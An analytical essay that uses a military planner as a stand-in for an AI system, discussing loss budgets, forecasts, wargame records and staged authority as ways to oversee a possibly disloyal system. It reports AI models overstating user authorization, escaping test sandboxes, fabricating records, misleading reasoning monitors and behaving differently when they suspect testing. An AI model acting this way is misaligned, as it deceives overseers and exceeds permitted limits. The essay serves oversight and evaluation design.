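Economists say that someone has a *hidden type* when they have a characteristic the other side can't observe. Here a loyal planner wants only what its commanders want, and a disloyal one also pursues something else. Before the campaign, the general thinks there is a 5% chance that the planner is disloyal. Suppose a planner of either type would lose the far bank with probability 0.3 and, if it did, would call the loss intended with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so after the loss and the explanation the general should still think there is a 5% chance that the planner is disloyal.

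Calling a loss intended has no downside for the planner, so loyal and disloyal planners both do it. A tight loss budget leaves a disloyal planner less room to pursue the other aim, but the planner might agree to it anyway, since refusing would look suspicious. The general then still doesn't know the planner's type, but has limited what a disloyal one can take.

The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured such a figure for a military planner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so is judging its own products, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both undiscovered and present in every situation. It considers misalignment that appears only in some situations separately, and admits that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This kind should worry the general more, because a planner could serve the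 general's aims on ordinary days and pursue others only when a real port is at stake.

### How much a disloyal planner can take

Suppose taking the port requires 50 casualties a day, or 1,500 over the thirty days. A disloyal planner adds casualties that serve its own aim, and these extra casualties are called *diversion*. If the general accepts every explanation after the fact, only the size of the army limits diversion.

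Now suppose the planner has declared a budget of 60 casualties a day, or 1,800 in total. Honest forecasts are often wrong, so the general tolerates an overrun of 200. Each night the staff add up all losses so far, and the general halts the campaign if the total has reached the budget to date plus 200.

| Diverted per day | Total diverted if the general accepts every explanation | Total diverted under the budget |
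|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 300, never halted |
| 16 | 480 | 480, never halted |
| 30 | 900 | 300, halted on day 10 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 300, halted on day 3 |

A greedy planner gets caught early, and a patient one can't take much. In general,

diversion ≤ budget + tolerated error − losses the plan really needed

By day 30 this comes to 1,800 + 200 − 1,500 = 500. If the general has no idea how many losses the plan really needed, there is still a limit, but it is a bad one, at the full 2,000.

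Much of the protection against diversion comes from the dates. With a single limit of 2,000 for the whole campaign, a planner diverting 100 soldiers a day would not reach it until day 14, after diverting 1,400. Better forecasting also helps. If the staff could predict casualties well enough to cut the tolerance to 100, the most a planner could divert would fall from 500 to 400. But cutting the tolerance without better forecasts would halt loyal planners after a week of unusually high casualties.

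The budget has two gaps. The staff count losses only at night, so one reckless order could push losses past the limit before anyone noticed. The general should therefore personally approve any order that risks more than a day or two of normal losses. The budget also limits only what the army counts, so a planner seeking more authority or computing power could gain them without causing extra casualties.

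### Why good forecasts don't prove loyalty

Two planners each gave a 95% chance that the brigade would lose the far bank, and it did. One planner wanted to draw the enemy north, and the other wanted to protect its data links. Both get a Brier score of 0.0025 because their forecasts covered only whether the brigade would lose the far bank, not why.

Suppose the general thinks there is a 60% chance that the planner is competent and, separately, a 5% chance that it is disloyal. Whether loyal or not, a competent planner earns a good score on the campaign's milestones 90% of the time, and an incompetent one 30%. After a good score, the chance that the planner is competent rises to 82%, while the chance that it is disloyal stays at 5%. The chance that it is both competent and disloyal rises slightly, from 3% to 4%.

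A disloyal planner has to announce its losses in advance to forecast accurately. If it forecasts on day 1 that most of the bridging equipment will be gone by day 6, an engineer can ask what the army gets in return. Leaving the loss out would make the forecast wrong and lower the planner's score. Although a good score doesn't show that a planner is loyal, the forecasts are useful against a disloyal one as long as somebody reads them before the campaign and asks what each loss is for.

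### What the loss bought, and for whom

In his cost accounting approach, Heuer asked whether an enemy would give up so much for a deception. The general can similarly ask whether a loyal planner would have given up so much for the port. The CIA could only guess how much the KGB would give up to protect a mole, but the general's own government decides how much the port is worth.

Suppose the government would accept at most 3,000 casualties to be certain of taking the port. Each percentage point added to the chance of taking it is then worth at most about 30 casualties. If giving up the far bank raised that chance from 67% to 72%, a loyal planner should have accepted no more than 150 casualties for it, but the army suffered 350. The staff can also ask an outside planner how to draw the reserves north with the fewest casualties. If a decoy crossing would have worked nearly as well with 100 casualties,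 someone has to explain why the army suffered 250 more.

The planner may have overestimated the benefit, so a sacrifice that outweighs its benefit shows only that something is wrong. The next step is to check who else gained. Perhaps headquarters responded to the loss of the bridging equipment by putting all the remaining bridges under the planner's direct control. That could be a sensible response to a shortage, but it is also a gain for the planner that was not listed in the original plan.

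Someone other than the planner should estimate the 5-point benefit, because a disloyal planner can make any loss look worthwhile by exaggerating what it gained. That estimate will also be hard to obtain, since few governments will say how many casualties a port is worth.

### Losses with a pattern

A single loss that outweighs what it gained is probably a mistake. Repeated losses deserve more attention if they keep weakening the people who could stop the planner, or if they are regularly followed by requests for more troops, more data or faster approval.

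A hypothetical army has 20 battalions, six of them led by commanders who often overrule the system. Four battalions suffer heavy losses, including three of those six. If the losses had fallen at random, the chance of three or more coming from that group would be about 6%. This is evidence against the system, but it is weaker if suspicious staff looked for many patterns. If they checked ten unrelated ones, each with a 6% chance of appearing by accident, they would find at least one nearly half the time.

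They can avoid this by naming the pattern on day 1. If a disloyal planner would produce it half the time, seeing it should raise the chance of disloyalty from 5% to about 30%. That justifies an investigation but not a verdict. Commanders who overrule the system may also have been given the hardest sectors, where they have the most reason to object and face the heaviest fighting.

A planner can exceed its authority to do its job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around its restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A planner that exaggerates its orders so that it can take the junction on time would look much like one that wants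 power for itself, and the general should stop both.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers have tested whether the reasons language models give for their answers match what drove those answers, mostly using exam questions. None of these experiments shows a system passing off losses as deliberate sacrifices in a military campaign.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers then rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hint. This is the closest laboratory result to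 a planner inventing a purpose for a lost bridgehead, though the models were only answering test questions.

Other results are more encouraging. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer D. Models trained to reason before answering admitted the influence of such cues much more reliably than other models. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of honesty. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's written reasoning a good reflection of what it goes on to do.

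Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. The staff could run a similar test by asking one copy of the system why losing the far bank helps the plan, and another copy why holding it helps. If both answers are equally persuasive, the general should ignore how persuasive the first one was.

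*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a stricter test. A researcher changes the factor that was decisive in the model's stated reasoning and checks whether its behavior changes as that reasoning implied. The port system's stated reason for giving up the bank was to draw reserves away from the road. To test this, the staff could give the copy they froze on day 1 a map with no reserves near that road. If the copy still gives up the bank, the reserves were probably not the reason. The result is less clear if the copy detects that the map is false.

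A good explanation can also mislead the person or program checking it. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, one OpenAI model reviewed records of violations by another. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A cautious staff could have one officer judge the loss before hearing the system's explanation and a second officer judge it after hearing the explanation. If only the second officer approves, the explanation persuaded that officer, and the staff should check its claims.

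### Deception and rule-breaking in tests

In their own tests, AI developers have found systems that break rules and sometimes hide it, but little sign of long-term plots. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. But it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had finished a task, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception.

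Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the limits of an AISI cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Its successors appear to behave better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 39% of one set of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

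An AI system that can mislead its overseers may not be willing to. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could mislead the programs monitoring their reasoning when testers told them to, but broke security and safety rules less often overall than an earlier model. AISI found that two Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it cautions that models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* stated that developers still can't guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

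The general can't infer from these results how likely a disloyal planner is. But they suggest that the more likely danger at present is a system that cuts corners to complete the task it was given and then misreports what it did. Such a system might waste a brigade to meet the deadline for the junction and report the loss as a sacrifice.

### Asking several AIs

Hill and Blair propose trusting a plan when several independently built AIs converge on it, instead of relying on explanations. If the AIs disagree, humans can use the disagreement to decide where to look. Hill and Blair want both checks to run at machine speed, so that commanders see only what has passed them.

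Shared mistakes, like the Go programs' weakness against rings, make agreement among checkers weaker evidence that a plan is sound. If a bad plan gets past each of three checkers 20% of the time and their errors are independent, it gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. If half the bad plans that get past a given checker get past all three, the figure is 10%.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An army that buys the best planner from each of three companies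 may therefore get planners whose errors are less independent than it expects.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the researchers had no way to tell which model was right without already knowing the answer.

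Asking one model many times is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 50 answers from the same model to each of a set of hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and it would have done better on easier questions. In a small follow-up, Claude models made some of the same confident mistakes as the GPT models.

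All these studies used questions with a known answer and mostly a short list of options. A campaign offers far more choices, so two planners are unlikely to propose the same bad plan by accident or to agree on a good one. If Hill and Blair's planners design campaigns separately, they may disagree nearly every time, and humans would have to examine everything. It would be more practical to give the checkers one plan and ask them to find its weaknesses.

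A checker can also be too weak to recognize a good plan. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake. This is a problem for Hill and Blair, who want AI for its surprising ideas, because if one planner is much better than the rest, the others are most likely to reject its best ideas.

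Their second check has better support. The Colombian results suggest that a lone dissenter often has useful information, so the general should find out what its answer was based on and send a drone to check. The staff should also measure how much the planners' errors overlap before relying on their agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of answers in which at least one model was wrong and counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. The staff could calculate this from past exercises for questions that have since been settled, such as where the enemy's reserves were.

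Cross-checking can also catch a planner that pursues other aims, provided the checkers don't share those aims. Three systems trained on similar simulated campaigns might all give too much priority to protecting their data links, and none would flag another for doing so.

### What suspicion does to a loyal planner

Hill and Blair's worry about delay is a serious objection to this checking. Suppose the staff test the planner's loyalty every night for thirty nights, and the test wrongly flags a loyal planner 10% of the time. A loyal planner would have only a 4% chance of never being flagged. If 5% of planners are disloyal and the test catches 90% of them, about two-thirds of the planners flagged on any one night are loyal.

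Each false alarm harms the operation at the river. If the general holds back the southern column for two days while the staff investigate, the enemy may use those days to reinforce the junction. The delay could turn a sacrifice that was working into a pointless loss, which would then seem to confirm the suspicion. The CIA lost loyal agents in the same way during its hunt for the master plot.

A loss budget reduces the need for suspicion. As long as losses stay within it, the planner can give orders at full speed without justifying each one, and the general can save slow, laborious checks for overruns and irreversible orders. A planner that may be disloyal can be worth keeping for the rest of a campaign. Suppose it would take the port with 1,500 necessary casualties and at most 500 more that serve its other aims, while the staff's own plan would result in 2,600. Keeping the planner would then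 mean at least 600 fewer casualties. But this comparison leaves out the harm the planner could do later if it uses this campaign to gain authority over the next.

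## What wargames and exercises can prove about a planner

A planner's authority in its next campaign should depend on its record, and before its first campaign that record comes only from wargames and exercises. Hill and Blair write that the military has long understood that "trust is earned through results". When the plan seems to be failing and the system reports that it isn't, the general at the river needs to know how often the system has gone on to win from such a position.

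### Counting recoveries instead of wins

Wargames can test a planner's claim that setbacks were intended by measuring how often the planner won from positions that independent judges called failing and the planner called intended. The overall win rate doesn't measure this, because it mostly reflects games in which nothing went badly wrong.

Suppose two planners each play 200 simulated campaigns for the port. Halfway through each game, judges who haven't heard the planner's explanation decide whether the plan is failing. If they say it is, the planner must state at once whether it intended the losses so far. The invented results are:

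| Position at the halfway point | Planner A won | Planner B won |
|---|---|---|
| Judges saw no failure | 143 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| Judges said failing, planner said intended | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Judges said failing, planner admitted a mistake | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All games | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 |

Both planners won 85% of their games, but planner A recovered from 80% of the setbacks it called intended and only 30% of those it admitted were mistakes. If its claims were unrelated to whether it recovered, chance would produce a gap that large in its favor less than 1% of the time. Planner B recovered from 40% of the setbacks it called sacrifices and 30% of the others, so its claims are weak evidence that a setback was intended.

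With only thirty positions, the 95% interval for planner A's recovery rate runs from about 61% to 92%. Whether that justifies waiting depends on the alternative. If switching to the staff's own plan would take the port half the time with similar losses, even the bottom of the range favors waiting, but if switching would work 75% of the time, the record doesn't show which choice is better. To estimate the rate to within 5 points, the army would need about 250 such positions, which means more than 1,600 games.

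As with the road junction, a recovery doesn't show that the planner intended the loss, only that it can get out of trouble.

The figure can mislead if the judges are too pessimistic. One check is to have experienced officers play on from the same 30 positions. If they win 22, the positions were not as bad as the judges thought. A planner could also inflate its record by giving up worthless hills and then winning, so judges should call a position failing only if they would have stopped the plan there. A win with twice the allowed losses shouldn't count as a recovery.

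### What a flawless record leaves open

Suppose planner A had won all 30 games. If its true failure rate in such positions is f, the chance of 30 straight wins is (1 − f)³⁰. A planner that fails 9.5% of the time would therefore still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n games without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. That is 10% after 30 games, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

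The rule assumes that the games are independent. The army may learn little more from thirty games on the same stretch of river against the same enemy doctrine than from three or four. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which tested eight language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They asked every question five times but treated each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis.

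A model's answer to a question was also a poor predictor of its answer when asked again. The five runs differed only in the order of the answer options, yet all five gave the same answer to just 43% of the escalation questions. If a planner built on such a model handles a lost bridgehead well once, the staff should give it the same position again before drawing any conclusion.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

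The best-known military trials of AI planning tools are the US Air Force's DASH experiments. In DASH 2, in summer 2025, six company teams and one military team built software that matches weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But he said not all of the software's options were viable, and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen without allowing for cloud.

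The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both accounts can be right, since people also propose plans that don't work. The official account adds that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This claim resembles the near-miss defense that Tetlock's experts used, though it may well be true. Someone would have to run the adjusted version on new problems to show that it does better than the 70% scored in the trial.

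In DASH 3, the later experiment, the best AI tool's options were viable about twice as often as people's. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and generating options is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. Henley adds that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

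These were sensible choices for an experiment meant to challenge people and improve software. But the published figures don't include what happened to any option after a setback, so they can't show how often a tool recovers.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment but gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund says there that the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those the general faces, but they will be harder to score.

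### Language models in crisis games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is one of several studies that have put language models and people through the same political crisis. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional clash between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated teams agreed with one another far too readily, and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now old, but changing the players' characters is still a good test, because a simulated enemy commander who behaves the same whatever his character is a poor opponent for a planner.

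*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, this fell to 16% to 33%. All the models chose more severe actions in the second round, though their explanations across the games were mostly about stability and cooperation.

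Solopova and colleagues point out that a planner's agreement with people doesn't show which of them played better. A superhuman planner should often disagree with experts. But the drop in agreement in the second round still matters to anyone who decides to trust a planner after watching its opening moves, because setbacks come later.

Other comparisons are too small to show how often a planner would succeed. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a committee of people and a committee run by GPT-4 managing the same imaginary Taiwan crisis. One crisis can still raise good questions about how the two differ.

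### Nuclear games with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation and forecast each other's moves. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

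| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Someone who saw only the first column would have ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last for a campaign with a deadline. The number of games is small, and even six wins out of six are compatible with a true loss rate of 39%. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

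One game shows how hard it is to tell whether a recovery was planned. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A judge would have said GPT-5.2 was losing just before the threat, but an admirer could later claim that its restraint had been a trap. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 deliberately exploited its reputation for restraint or behaved differently because of the deadline. This counted as a victory in the game, but few governments would approve of threatening to start a nuclear war to take a port.

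At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. A planner that never makes concessions would be bad at deciding when to give up on its plan, and its explanations after a setback would probably favor continuing.

The game itself may have produced some of this behavior. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a few nuclear crises in which AI players could write their own moves. The two sides avoided war, even after one got new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson explicitly ordered one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't tell whether the stated goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results, and they propose running a single model a few hundred times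 to find out. For the port, the staff should test the planner with the exact objective it will receive in the campaign, because "take the port by day 30" and "take the port if the losses stay acceptable" may produce very different plans.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks (2026) that games between AIs offer little understanding of a nuclear conflict under human control. They are right about the games as forecasts of war, but an army deciding whether to buy one of these models as a planner needs to know how the model behaves.

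### When the staff defers to the machine

A planner's record also depends on the people working with it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a planning tool that ran GPT-4o. Its first plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to fix the plan and nearly lost the game as a result.

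In another exercise that month, Army strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario and their papers didn't mention Taiwan, and neither did the AI. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI by design cannot reason about the unforeseen. But they call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises with a now-outdated model can't support such a broad conclusion. The first exercise is better evidence about people, because an officer kept deferring to a plan after the team had found its flaw.

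Wilcox and Metcalf recommend breaking models in training before using them in operations. An army could also test its staff by planting errors in exercise plans. If officers catch only 8 of 20, the general can infer very little from their silence about the bridgehead.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An army can spoil a wargame's record by deciding beforehand who should win. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a wargame that Congress had ordered. It cost $250 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, and combined computer simulation with live forces.

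Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side. The Spokesman-Review reports that he sent sensitive messages by courier and signaled to aircraft with lanterns to avoid radio chatter. He then attacked the American fleet by surprise, using commercial ships and other unconventional means. The simulated battle group lost in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

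Van Riper wanted to keep attacking, but an adjudicator ruled that his attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war, and the organizers refloated all but four of the virtual ships. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win in the end.

Van Riper's declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), quotes the planning documents, which defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The experiment would therefore count as a success whether the concept worked or needed rewriting. The definition did not allow for a finding that the concept was wrong and should be dropped.

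The organizers had a reasonable defense for restoring the sunken ships. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* explains that the purpose was to assess warfighting concepts using real headquarters, with more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. If the game had ended when the fleet sank, most of them would have had little left to do. Restoring the ships let everyone test what they had come to test. The adjudicator may also have been right that the simulation had made the attack too easy.

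But if the organizers use that defense, they can't also cite the final victory as evidence of what would happen against an enemy free to act as it chose. An Air Force general said after the exercise that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defenses. The exercise is weak support for that claim because it limited what the enemy could do. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a wargame, and write that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had played on the opposing side, so he isn't a neutral judge.

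Restoring lost forces would especially undermine a recovery rate, because a defeat could then count as a recovery. Suppose umpires had restored planner A's forces in 6 of its 24 recoveries. Counting those six as defeats, planner A recovered in 18 of 30 games, or 60%, with an interval of about 41% to 77%. An army that needs to continue the exercise can record a loss when the fleet sinks, then refloat the ships and continue training.

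### Why a good record may not carry over

Even an honest record of results shows only how a planner performs under the conditions of the games. If ferries never break down in the simulator, a planner can win hundreds of games with plans that depend on them. Running more games will give a more precise estimate of how often it wins with perfect ferries, but won't test its plans against breakdowns. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests language models on 136 military scenarios, acknowledges that simplifying the scenarios limits how far its findings apply to real combat.

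League and Dawson make the same point about AI players. A thousand runs of one model all share its biases, and repetition can't reveal them. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation in the game. An AI general that repeats history might look brilliant in an exercise based on a famous campaign. A better test would change the campaign, for example by moving a river or doubling the enemy's reserves, and check whether the planner's orders change sensibly.

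A real enemy will also study the planner, just as the researchers who beat KataGo studied that program. So the opposing side in an exercise should have time to practice against a copy of the planner and a reward for beating it, and the organizers should not restore ships it has sunk. AI can play some of these opponents. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI, and reports that AI can keep up effective pressure on human decision-makers. But an AI opponent may have the same blind spots as the planner, so people should play the enemy in some games.

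The most important decisions are the rarest, and no army has a record of how a planner handles the threat of nuclear attack in a real war. League and Dawson point out that no wartime data exists from the highest levels of escalation to check a model against. Payne's results suggest that behavior under mild pressure is a poor guide to behavior at those levels.

A record also applies to only one version of the software. Claude Mythos 5.2 went outside its test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had, but the next update may not be an improvement, and a vendor could install it in the middle of a campaign. League and Dawson want researchers to fix the model version during a study, if necessary by storing the model on their own computers. An army should do the same during a campaign. Before adopting an update, the staff could test it on the old failing positions and on new ones the vendor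 has never seen, then compare its recovery rate with the previous version's.

### Planners that suspect a test

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. AISI found that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Neither finding shows that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

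A military planner's suspicion that it is in an exercise could distort its record in either direction. The planner might sacrifice brigades freely because no real soldiers will die, or it might be unusually careful because it expects to be scored, and then accept much heavier losses in the war.

Exercises are the least reliable guide to how a planner will behave in war when it can tell the two apart. A planner that suspects a test everywhere, including in real operations, may behave consistently. The staff could give a frozen copy of the planner a mix of reports, some from exercises and some from past operations with the dates and place names changed, and ask it to plan the next day. If it accepts twice the casualties in one group in otherwise similar situations, its exercise record is a poor guide. The staff could also ask it to guess which reports are real. If it guesses correctly far more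 often than chance, the exercises need to look more like war, with late messages, contradictory reports and misspelled village names.

### From simulation to limited authority

No single kind of test can answer all these doubts, so an army should extend a planner's authority in stages:

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of simulated campaigns | The recovery rate inside the simulator, to within a few points | Whether the simulator is right |
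| Dozens of wargames against free human opponents | Whether people can find its weaknesses, and whether the staff catch its errors | Whether real units can carry out its orders |
| A few live exercises | Whether the ferries, radios and troops perform as the plan assumes | How troops and commanders behave when the enemy is really shooting |
| Shadowing a real operation without giving orders | Whether its forecasts hold up on real reports | What its own orders would have led to |
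| Limited authority | The results of real orders on a small scale | Whether it behaves the same way when the stakes are higher |

The Air Force already plans part of a path from testing to wartime use. In Henley's account of the later DASH experiment, an officer says the service can move a tool to the classified networks used in war once the laboratory has validated it. How much protection this gives depends on what "validated" means. The military should set a numerical requirement before the trial, such as that the tool recover from at least 70% of failing positions against opponents who are free to attack as they like.

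A planner given limited authority should start with decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and reversible. It might first schedule supply convoys. After 300 without a serious failure, the rule of three puts its rate of serious failure for convoys below about 1%. This is almost no evidence that it can judge when to give up a bridgehead, so the next step might be to let it withdraw a company from an outpost that the company can retake the same day. Each step needs its own limit on losses and a separate record. If the planner breaks a limit or gets a major update, it should go back at least one step.

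Working through these stages delays the benefits of a good planner, and an enemy that skips them may gain an advantage for a while. But most of the early stages cause no deaths and can run in peacetime. The last stage will always have little real data, because an army may send out 300 convoys in a month but will never lose 30 real bridgeheads under the same planner. The recovery rate for sacrifices on that scale will always come mostly from simulations, so people should keep the authority to approve those sacrifices longest.
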